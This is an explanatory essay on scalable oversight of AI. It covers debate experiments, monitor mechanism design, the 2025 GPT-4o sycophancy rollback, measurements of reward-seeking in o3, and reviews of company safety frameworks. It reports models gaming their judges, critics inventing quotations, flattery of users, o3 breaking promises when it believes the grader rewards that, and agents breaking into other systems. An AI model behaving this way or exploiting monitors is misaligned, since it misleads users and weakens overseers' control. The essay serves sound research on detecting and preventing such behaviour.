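In 2019 and 2020, researchers at OpenAI tested debate with people as the debaters, since AI systems could not yet argue well enough. They ran into a problem that Beth Barnes described in 2020, called obfuscated arguments. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) explains that a dishonest debater breaks a false claim into smaller ones and hides the flaw in one that is easy to write but extremely hard to refute.

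Suppose Alice defends a false answer with a 100-step argument. One step is wrong, but neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob is sure the conclusion is false, and he has to pick a step to challenge. If he picks at random, he finds the flaw one time in a hundred, and Alice wins the other 99. The judge can't solve this by distrusting long arguments, because some true answers need them too, and the judge can't tell the sound ones from the flawed ones.

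The human experiments did not disprove the 2018 theorem, just as New Zealand's auctions did not disprove the second-price theorem. But the theorem assumed an opponent who could find every error, and the experiments showed how much debate depends on this assumption.

### Debates about a hidden text

For the next few years, most tests gave the debaters an advantage that researchers could control. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes the usual design. Two debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge has not read. They defend rival answers to a question about it and can show the judge verified quotations. Researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is right only half the time. Consultancy stands in for ordinary training on human approval, where one system tries to please one judge.

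Experiments on debate have had mixed results, which Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) review in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2022, short debates between people did not help judges. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues allowed longer debates, and judges were right 84 percent of the time with debate and 74 percent with consultancy. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI debaters. AI judges reached 76 percent accuracy, compared with 48 percent without help, and human judges reached 88 percent, compared with 60 percent. Making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy further. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) showed for the first time, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, that training models to win debates could also make judges more accurate.

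These results may depend heavily on the story being hidden from the judge. A judge who can trust quotations from the story has some reliable evidence, which overseers of a stronger AI system may lack. In 2024, another team, led by Zachary Kenton at Google DeepMind, ran debates in which the judge could see everything but was a weaker model. In this setup, debate did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer alone.

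In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested similar pairs of stronger and weaker models on code, logic and mathematics. Debate did better than consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. Their paper *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games, in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in skill. The success rate fell in all four games as the overseen system got stronger.

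Carro and colleagues ran their own experiments with 507 human judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technical developments, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Debate raised the share of right answers from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while consultancy left it about the same (51.3 percent before and 48.8 after). When several judges took a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

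This is good evidence that debate can change the minds of people who are wrong, though random guessing would have scored 50 percent. The 507 judges were split across five experiments, so each comparison involves far fewer people. Carro and colleagues write that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the rise on those questions, from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, could easily have been chance.

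AI judges gained less. GPT-5.2 without planted beliefs improved from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent. In panels of identical AI judges, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. More varied panels showed the opposite pattern. The weakness of AI judges is a serious problem for debate as a training method, because training needs far more verdicts than people have time to give.

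### A repair for obfuscated arguments

In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate, a version in which nobody has to find the flaw. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, assigns each a probability of being true. The prover then picks the claim whose probability it judges least accurate and breaks that one down. This continues until a claim is simple enough to check. The estimator does well if its probabilities are accurate.

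In the earlier argument with 100 steps, the estimator can't identify the wrong step, so it gives each one a 99 percent chance of being right. The prover can't identify it either, so it can't pick a step where 99 percent is a bad estimate. If every step must hold and errors are independent, the conclusion has only a 37 percent chance of being true (0.99 to the power of 100), so the trick fails.

An honest argument with the same structure would fail too. The protocol therefore requires arguments to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the steps hardly affect the conclusion. A prover with several independent reasons for a claim could meet this condition. But the guarantee does not cover a true claim whose only known proof is a long chain of steps that fails if any one step fails, and nobody knows how many important questions depend on proofs of this kind.

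Marie Buhl and colleagues also published a sketch of a debate-based safety case in 2025. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, in this case AI research inside a company, where a dishonest system might sabotage the work. The argument depends on four claims: the system has become good at debate, being good at debate makes it mostly honest, it stays honest once in use, and the work can tolerate some errors. This division is useful because each claim needs its own evidence. The theorems mainly concern the second claim, and even there they don't establish what training will produce.

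Guan and Hou tested whether models could learn prover-estimator debate. They started with a very small, one-billion-parameter model and used questions about long passages of text. After each round they adjusted the estimator towards more accurate probabilities, and every fifth round they trained the prover on its rewards. Larger commercial models checked the final claims.

Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60 percent, and the prover barely changed from its starting model. Models of three and eight billion parameters did no better. In one printed debate, the smaller claims had little to do with the larger ones, and the estimator kept giving answers near 50 percent.

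Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way models learn, and they deny that scale alone explains it. That denial is hard to accept on this evidence, because a model that can't break a claim into relevant parts can't play the game. A laboratory auction would likewise prove little if the bidders couldn't read the rules. Guan and Hou also didn't test obfuscated arguments, the problem the protocol was meant to solve. They don't regard their result as a refutation, and prover-estimator debate is still essentially a theory that nobody has tested with capable participants.

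### Training with debate

The best evidence for ordinary debate comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge scores a model's work and training reinforces whatever scores well. Reward hacking happens when the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its scores rise while its work gets worse.

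The team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. In the ordinary version, the trained model played Alice, who wrote a solution, and the judge voted eight times on whether her final answer was right. Her reward was the share of votes in her favour. In the debate version, the same model also played Bob, who wrote a critique of the solution before the judge voted. If Alice won six of the eight votes, she received 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The researchers had the true answers but used them only to measure progress.

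Without Bob, Alice's accuracy rose at first and then fell, even though her rewards kept rising. She had learned to insert remarks that seemed to come from the judge. By the time training was 30 percent complete, about 90 percent of her solutions imitated another participant in this way. With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy remained close to its peak.

That peak was 74.7 percent with debate and 72.6 percent without it, while a model trained directly on the true answers reached 77.3 percent. The gain is small, but it matters more that accuracy did not collapse, because on a task without known answers, developers could not tell when a decline had begun and training should stop.

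The success depended on a word limit, which is not part of the 2018 theorem. In early runs Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long texts. Kenton and colleagues then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, with penalties for exceeding the limit. They think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless some such rule restrains them. However, Bob may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error. Roth thought market designers should take responsibility for details like the need for a word limit, which came to light only when somebody built a working version.

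Bob did not become honest either. He was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but his reward depended on Alice losing, and late in training he rarely conceded anything. He pointed out real gaps but also quibbled about the wording of the problems. When the researchers weakened the judge, he invented quotations. Letting Alice reply to him helped the weakened judge, even though her replies were full of capital letters and accusations. Irving and colleagues had hoped that both debaters would end up trying to tell the truth. In this experiment the answers improved without that, which is encouraging for users who see only the answers but differs from what the theory predicted.

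The critic did more damage in a similar experiment. In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) found that debate training made solutions more accurate, but the judge rejected more and more of the correct ones. In the longer version, the critic learned to agree with a solution at first and then attack it in the final turn, when nobody could reply. Wells and colleagues blame the rules for giving the critic the last word and no incentive to be honest. Their reported results come from a single run of each version.

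Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs training. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) used a substitute for training that takes less compute, in which a model writes many answers and the researchers keep those that do best with the judge. More rounds of debate made the judge harder to exploit, but improving the critic along with the solver had no measurable benefit. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that an untrained critic was no better than having none. The results may differ because picking the best of many answers can only find tricks that a model already uses occasionally, whereas training can teach it new ones that a fixed critic may not be able to counter.

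Kenton and colleagues also tested something close to the claim that lies are easier to refute than to tell. They used the true answers to reward Bob for persuading the judge of the right verdict. Bob could learn to recognise wrong solutions, but learning to convince the judge was slow and much harder, at least with the judge they used.

In all of these experiments, the models solved problems with known answers and nobody relied on the results, so debate has not yet had a trial like eBay's pilot.

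### When the overseer is biased too

An AI judge may have leanings of its own. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, study this with a simple model. The right action is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only a strong AI system can see it. The human's loss is the square of the distance between the action taken and the right one. The system may be biased, aiming too high by a fixed amount. A weaker AI monitor can't see the right action, but it can see the bias, perhaps by reading the system's reasoning.

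Suppose the monitor's bias is 0.1 and the system's is either 0.3 or zero. The human can give the monitor more or less power over the system.

The simplest power is approval, where the monitor either lets the system act freely or imposes the middle action, 0.5. In this example it always approves. The human's loss is then zero with an unbiased system and 0.3 squared, or 0.09, with a biased one. The human would prefer the middle action for a biased system, since the average loss would be only about 0.083. But the monitor is also biased toward high actions, so it tolerates more of the system's bias than the human would.

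A monitor with more power can forbid some actions. It would stop a biased system from going above 0.9, and an unbiased one from going below 0.2. The average loss is then 0.063 if the system is biased and 0.003 if it isn't.

When the monitor has the most power, it sets the system's rewards. It can then replace the system's bias with its own, so every action is 0.1 too high and the human always loses 0.01.

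| Monitor's power | Cost if the system is biased | Cost if it is unbiased | Best for the human when the chance of bias is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve or refuse | 0.090 | 0 | below 9.1% |
| Forbid some actions | 0.063 | 0.003 | 9.1% to 12.1% |
| Set rewards | 0.010 | 0.010 | above 12.1% |

If the chance of bias is *p*, the expected loss from approval is 0.09*p*, so setting rewards is better than approval once *p* exceeds one in nine. Forbidding actions is best only in a narrow range around that point, and its advantage there is small. At one in nine, its expected loss is 0.0094, compared with 0.01 for each of the other two.

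Bergemann and colleagues then show that the human can avoid even the loss of 0.01. The human gives the monitor a fixed menu of reward schedules, one for each bias the system might have, rather than letting the monitor set any rewards it likes. The right schedule cancels the system's bias exactly, while a wrong one leads the system to take an extreme action that would be very bad for the monitor.

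Suppose the system's bias can take other values as well, and in this case it is 0.3. If the monitor chose the schedule for 0.2, that would leave the extra 0.1 that the monitor wants. But if the extreme action is 1.8, the system would then choose 1.8 whenever the right action was above 0.9. The monitor's average loss would be 0.056, compared with 0.01 if it honestly chose the schedule for 0.3. It therefore chooses honestly, and the human loses nothing. The human needs to know only an upper limit on the monitor's bias, not its exact value.

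The weakness of this scheme is that an honest mistake has the same effect as a lie. If the monitor misreads a bias of 0.3 as 0.2, the human loses about 0.081 on average. If the monitor could set rewards freely, the loss from the same mistake would be only 0.04. So when the monitor is slightly inaccurate, a mechanism that is perfect in theory could do worse than a cruder one.

This work is still at the stage of theory, and Bergemann and colleagues call it preliminary. A testbed would have to check several assumptions:

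- The monitor can measure the system's bias accurately.
- The bias is a stable quantity that doesn't depend on the task or on what the right action is.
- The system responds to rewards as the model predicts, including rewards for extreme actions that it may never have tried.
- The monitor pursues its own aim and doesn't make deals with the system.
- The monitor's bias stays within known limits while the system learns.
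- The system behaves the same way when it can tell that it is in a test.
- Results for a single decision still hold when the system takes a long series of actions, each depending on the last.

Kenton and colleagues' experiment casts doubt on the fifth assumption. Their judge never changed, but without a critic its verdicts became less accurate as Alice learned which mistakes it made. An overseer's bias can therefore grow simply because the system it oversees has learned to exploit it. Bergemann and colleagues cite this experiment as similar in spirit to letting a monitor set rewards, so the experiment would be a natural place to start testing their theory.

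### Markets in place of debates

Some proposals replace the contest between two debaters with trading. In market making, one model estimates how likely a claim is to be true, much as a market maker quotes a price. A second model, the trader, presents the argument that will change this estimate the most. The first model then revises its estimate, and the process repeats until the estimate settles. In principle, a misleading argument has little lasting effect, because a later argument can reverse it.

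Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tried this on questions about facts, common sense and ethics, with the same model in both roles. An eight-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 11 to 18 percentage points over its first answers, depending on the type of question. Most other models gained less, although a few matched or beat it on some sets of questions. The open model GPT-OSS-120B got worse on four of the five sets. Gho and colleagues also report accuracy up to 8 percent higher than with debate.

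The test shows that exchanging arguments can help some models correct themselves. It reveals little about incentives, because the researchers gave the trader instructions in a prompt rather than training it on profits. They also assumed that both models took part in good faith, so they did not test a deceptive one.

*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) examines a related problem. Suppose a buyer thinks an event has a 10 percent chance of happening. A seller knows one fact that would raise this estimate to 40 percent, and a second that would then lower it to 20. If the buyer pays for how useful the information seems at the time, the seller earns twice as much by withholding the second fact. Human evaluators create the same incentive when they reward an AI system for a persuasive but incomplete answer.

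Their solution lets the buyer's AI agent buy more information about an offer before deciding whether to accept it, and information about that information if necessary. They prove that a buyer who doesn't yet know what will be on offer should prefer this arrangement to any other in a broad class. They have also built a working server for such a market, but they report no experiments on how well it oversees AI systems, and they describe that part of the design as imperfect.

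The proposal by Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback* is at an earlier stage. They want to give people who rate AI answers a reason to make an effort and report honestly, by comparing each person's ratings with other people's. They have defined what such a mechanism should achieve and proposed one, but still "hope to prove" that it works.

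## The ChatGPT update withdrawn for flattery in 2025

In the debate experiments, Kenton and colleagues could tell that their model was fooling its judge because they knew the right answers. Chatbot developers often don't know the right answer, since nobody can look up the correct reply to someone who asks whether to leave a job, so they rely partly on what people prefer. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users too much. OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users before the launch, and they had liked it.

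### Training on what people prefer

Developers usually show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They use many such choices to train a second model, called a reward model, that scores answers. In the standard formula, if one answer scores *d* points more than another, the chance that a person prefers it is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). That chance is 73 percent for a one-point lead and 88 percent for a two-point lead. Developers adjust the reward model until its predictions fit the choices people made. The chatbot then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

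This process can turn a slight preference among the people comparing answers into a strong tendency in the chatbot. Suppose people choose a flattering answer over an equally good plain one 55 percent of the time. The reward model learns to score flattery 0.2 points higher. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the original chatbot. If the penalty has a weight of 0.1, the chatbot gets the highest score, net of the penalty, by multiplying its odds of flattering by e^(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. If it began by flattering half the time, it would end up flattering 88 percent of the time.

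### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI published two accounts of the update. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out on 29 April and said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The programmer Simon Willison called it "relatively thin". Willison (2025) much preferred the second, published on 2 May, which reminded him of the reports engineers write after a service fails.

According to that second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company scores answers on whether they are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, its published guide to how its models should behave. The weight given to each signal shapes how the chatbot behaves after training.

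The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree.

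Each change had looked good when OpenAI tested it separately, but such changes can still favour flattery when combined. Suppose, as an invented example, that a candid answer scores 10 points more than a flattering one, and two changes each cut this lead by 6. Either change alone leaves the candid answer 4 points ahead, but both together put the flattering answer 2 points ahead, and training begins to favour it.

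OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. A direct test would have been to retrain the model without the thumbs data and see whether the flattery went away, but neither account reports one.

### The tests and the decision to launch

OpenAI evaluated the combined model before launch. Its offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests mostly concerned harm by malicious users but also covered topics such as suicide and health. The company also had tests for deception and false statements, but used them more to track progress than to stop a launch.

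Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, a step OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody had asked them to look for, although the company had been discussing that risk for a while. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

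Finally, a small number of users tried the new model in an A/B test, which compares two versions by giving them to different people. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers shown side by side, and how much people use the product. The results were favourable. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of the testers' doubts alone, and it chose to launch, which in May it called "the wrong call".

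OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone on Friday. The company watched early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday the problem was clear. By OpenAI's account, the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late that night the company tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

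### Why the user trial did not help

OpenAI had trained the model partly on a new signal, users' thumbs-up, and the user trial then measured almost the same thing. A good result showed that the training had worked, but not that the answers were good for users. A larger trial would have measured approval more precisely but probably would have led to the same decision. eBay's public ratings had measured something other than satisfaction because buyers feared retaliation, but ChatGPT's users had no such fear and may have sincerely liked what they read.

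Average ratings can also hide rare but serious harm. Suppose the model gives one user in 10,000 dangerous encouragement in a given week. A trial with 10,000 people would include about one such user, and the average would hardly move. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so after the full launch about 50,000 people would have received such encouragement that week. Some of them may also have given the answer a thumbs-up.

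Only the expert testers had sensed that something was wrong without relying on users' approval. OpenAI's reluctance to act on a vague feeling is understandable, since a company that stopped every launch because somebody disliked the tone would release very little. But it could have run another test to follow up on their doubts, for example by showing the model the same business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and comparing the verdicts.

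A slower launch might have limited the damage. OpenAI went from a small trial to all its users in about two days, then took about two more days to notice the problem. A week at 5 percent of users would still have reached some 25 million people, probably enough for complaints to surface. The mistake was easy to reverse because OpenAI still had the old model, unlike the FCC's sale of licences to companies that went bankrupt. But OpenAI could not undo the advice people had already received.

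### Flattery without a reward for flattery

Removing the thumbs data might not be enough to prevent sycophancy. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a very small language model, with half a billion parameters, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint from the user, such as "Another person suggested D." They rewarded only correct answers and varied the share of correct hints from 10 to 90 percent.

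They then tested the model on 512 questions, each with two different wrong hints. If a model picks a wrong answer much more often when the hint suggests it, the hint is influencing the model. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint.

To explain this, Soubki and colleagues use the Price equation, which biologists developed to describe how traits spread under natural selection. Under this equation, if a trait is visible in the answers themselves, the change in how common it is after one training step equals the covariance between whether an answer has the trait and how much the step multiplies that answer's probability.

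Suppose a model follows the hint in half its answers. Of these, 60 percent are correct, compared with 20 percent of the others. One training step makes each correct answer 1.3 times as likely and each wrong one 0.8 times as likely. Hint-following answers then make up 0.5 × 0.6 × 1.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 of the total, or 55 percent. Hint-following has grown by five percentage points, although training doesn't reward it directly, because it is more common in the correct answers that training does reward. In the experiment, the equation's estimates closely matched the measured changes.

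Something similar could happen in a chatbot, since agreeing with users is often correct. But the experiment used a tiny model, which probably gained a lot from hints because it was poor at arithmetic. A model that could solve every problem would gain nothing from hints. Choosing a wrong option is also a much simpler fault than praising somebody's bad plan.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) examines more generally which training pressures make a trait spread. Teun van der Weij wrote it with colleagues at Apollo, which tests AI systems for misaligned behaviour, and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures these pressures separately, and they checked it on several models and training set-ups. The framework predicts that if developers use more varied tasks without more computing power, training will favour strategies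 that work across many tasks. One such strategy is to work out what the grader, the process that scores the model's answers, will reward.

A simplified example shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose training makes 1,000 updates, spread evenly over 100 kinds of task. Only 10 of those updates can reinforce a trick that works on one kind of task, but all 1,000 can reinforce a habit of guessing what the grader will reward. Similarly, in an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still become dominant if training is varied enough.

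### Pleasing the grader

A model that seeks its grader's approval is hard to recognise, because it behaves well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate approval-seeking from good behaviour by changing what a model believes about its grader.

Researchers from Apollo and OpenAI made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy then does what it believes the grader wants, the model is reward-seeking. Stating the grader's wishes in a prompt would have worked less well, because a model may doubt the statement or suspect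 a test.

They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, and then found that it could not finish the task without it. Their full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports how often each version broke the promise:

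| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version could therefore look very honest or very dishonest, depending on what it believed would earn a reward. Højmark and colleagues also used harmless choices of coding style and set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European regulation. As training went on, the model sided more with the grader. Its behaviour changed comparatively little when the documents set two of the other authorities against each other.

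To check the method, the researchers tried it on models whose leanings they already knew. They trained three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please graders and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy favoured. It also gave a higher reading for a version of the same model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. Copies of that version with opposite beliefs differed by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

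The pattern may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), a researcher writing as vigji tried to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no effect. The two models differ in many ways, perhaps including how much reinforcement learning they received, so it's hard to say which result is more typical. The o3 versions had also received no safety training, so the figures do not describe the model OpenAI's customers used.

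GPT-4o's training reward drew partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that pursued approval would have flattered users. If OpenAI now trains against flattery, a reward-seeking model might stop flattering only when it expects somebody to check. That is a reason to compare a model's test results with its behaviour in ordinary use.

### Whether OpenAI has repaired its process

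In May 2025 OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process, though it did not claim that its tests would catch every problem. It promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability and personality flaws as reasons to stop a launch, even when user trials looked good and the only evidence was a tester's judgement. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, improve its offline tests and user trials, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

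These promises address the main faults in the April decision. The company had also said in its first account that it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This may help with advice users later regret, but users who enjoy flattery may stay satisfied with it for years.

In June 2026 OpenAI described a set of realistic conversations for measuring and training traits such as honesty and openness to correction in models under pressure. It reported evidence that a small amount of this training can improve behaviour more broadly. Honesty under pressure is close to the opposite of sycophancy, but an overall improvement does not show how often ChatGPT flatters people who want to be flattered.

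Critics think the problem is larger than one faulty update. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* compares OpenAI's statements with its actions. A *New York Times* article about people whom a chatbot's answers had sent "spiraling" prompted the brief. Several American states have since sued OpenAI over harms they attribute to ChatGPT. OpenAI still decides for itself whether a tester's doubts outweigh a product's popularity. It published both of its accounts within two weeks of the launch, too early to show whether the new process works. Better evidence would be sycophancy scores for each new model, or an example of OpenAI holding back an update that users liked but its testers disliked.

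## Safety frameworks and outside review of AI companies

In April 2025 OpenAI had to decide, just before a launch, how much weight to give a few testers' doubts. Companies write safety frameworks to settle such questions in advance, at least for the most dangerous things a model might do. A framework sets a threshold, the level at which an ability would be dangerous. It describes how the company will test for that ability, which safeguards a model at the threshold needs, and what the company will do if those safeguards aren't ready.

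Suppose a company worries that its model could help amateurs make a toxin. It sets the threshold at doubling the share of novices who complete the main laboratory steps, then recruits 100 novices and gives half of them the model. Ten of the 50 without the model succeed, compared with 18 of the 50 with it. That is less than double, so the company may launch the model without special filters. But groups of 50 are small, and a model that truly doubles the success rate would stay below the threshold in about half of such tests.

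The burden of proof therefore matters as much as the threshold. If the company needs filters only when a test proves that the model has crossed the threshold, a small, noisy test helps it launch without them. Requiring filters unless a test proves that the model is below the threshold gives the company a reason to pay for a bigger test.

A safety framework is a mechanism for turning a company's test results into launch decisions. But the same company usually writes the rules, runs the test and announces the result. In the American spectrum auctions, telephone companies helped shape the rules, but the FCC counted the bids.

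### The pledge to pause

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each required. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. It dropped this unilateral pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

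Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings from using it for more than two years. Semafor reported more specific reasons for the revision. One executive had told *Time* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member preferred flexible responses to commitments that would bind the company in advance. The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), begins with recommendations for the whole industry, then covers Anthropic's own safety roadmap and regular risk reports, some of which outsiders review.

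Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful company adds one percentage point a year to the risk of disaster and two less careful rivals add three points each, for a total of seven. If the careful company pauses alone, its customers and staff move to the rivals, whose contributions rise to four points each, and the total rises to eight. If the pause persuades both rivals to stop, the total falls to zero. Pausing is then worthwhile if the chance of persuading them is above one in eight. The case for dropping the pledge therefore depends on that chance being small, and on the pausing company being safer than its rivals, as most companies probably believe they are.

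Critics were mostly concerned about trust. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider every AI company's safety commitments worthless. In November more than 1,000 people signed a statement about Anthropic's risk-taking, organised by the Center for AI Safety and described in its newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #86*). The statement was published the day before Anthropic sold shares to the public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Trust affects the arithmetic above because a pledge can persuade rivals only if they expect the company to keep it.

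Anthropic lists three more versions of the policy between April and May 2026, and its August risk report describes new thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Designers should revise thresholds that turn out to be badly drawn, but when a company revises a threshold that its own models are approaching, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is fixing a flaw or avoiding the threshold.

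### Practice reports and real ones

In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the danger that deployed models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. It rated the danger very low but not negligible, and described the exercise as practice for obligations that might come later. Two colleagues and METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report. METR's reviewers saw drafts with and without redactions for their *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and Anthropic and METR both revised their documents as a result.

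The February 2026 report under the new policy also covered the risk that AI systems might automate research and development. Anthropic had surveyed staff about how they used the models. METR (2026) found the survey too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but only because of evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. The rehearsal had been about sabotage, so it could hardly have exposed faults in a survey about research.

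METR has also run a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, it assessed whether AI agents used inside the four companies over the same four weeks might start a "rogue deployment", meaning that they would run without the company's permission or control. METR stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, no company had made it leave out anything important to its conclusions. Using the same period and reviewer for every company makes it harder for a company to look good by choosing its own questions. However, the companies took part voluntarily, so the pilot could not show what a reviewer would find at a company that chose not to.

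### METR's review of the August 2026 report

In its next report (August 2026, 186 pages), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) attributes the change to recent incidents in which Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' computers. Anthropic had also found a gap in the classifiers that screen for help with known chemical and biological weapons. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the gap went unnoticed for eleven months.

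Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and that severe, undetected misalignment that shows up everywhere is very unlikely. If a model is misaligned only in certain situations, the report argues, monitoring and other safeguards will probably prevent a catastrophe. The report also lists ways in which this could be wrong, for example if models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

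METR published its review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have blocked the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

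Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They put less weight on the safeguards or on training meant to make the models trustworthy. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. The limits on ability may not last, since Anthropic said that an unreleased model its staff already used heavily was noticeably better at many tasks than its best public one.

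The public version also left out examples that led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. A reader of the public report could therefore have accepted the conclusion partly because they trusted the monitoring more than the reviewers did.

A similar gap appeared on automated research, where Anthropic's warning threshold was a doubling of the pace of progress. The public report put the speed-up below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, with a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall "seems plausible". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. "Below two" was accurate, but readers might have assumed a much lower figure, such as 1.3.

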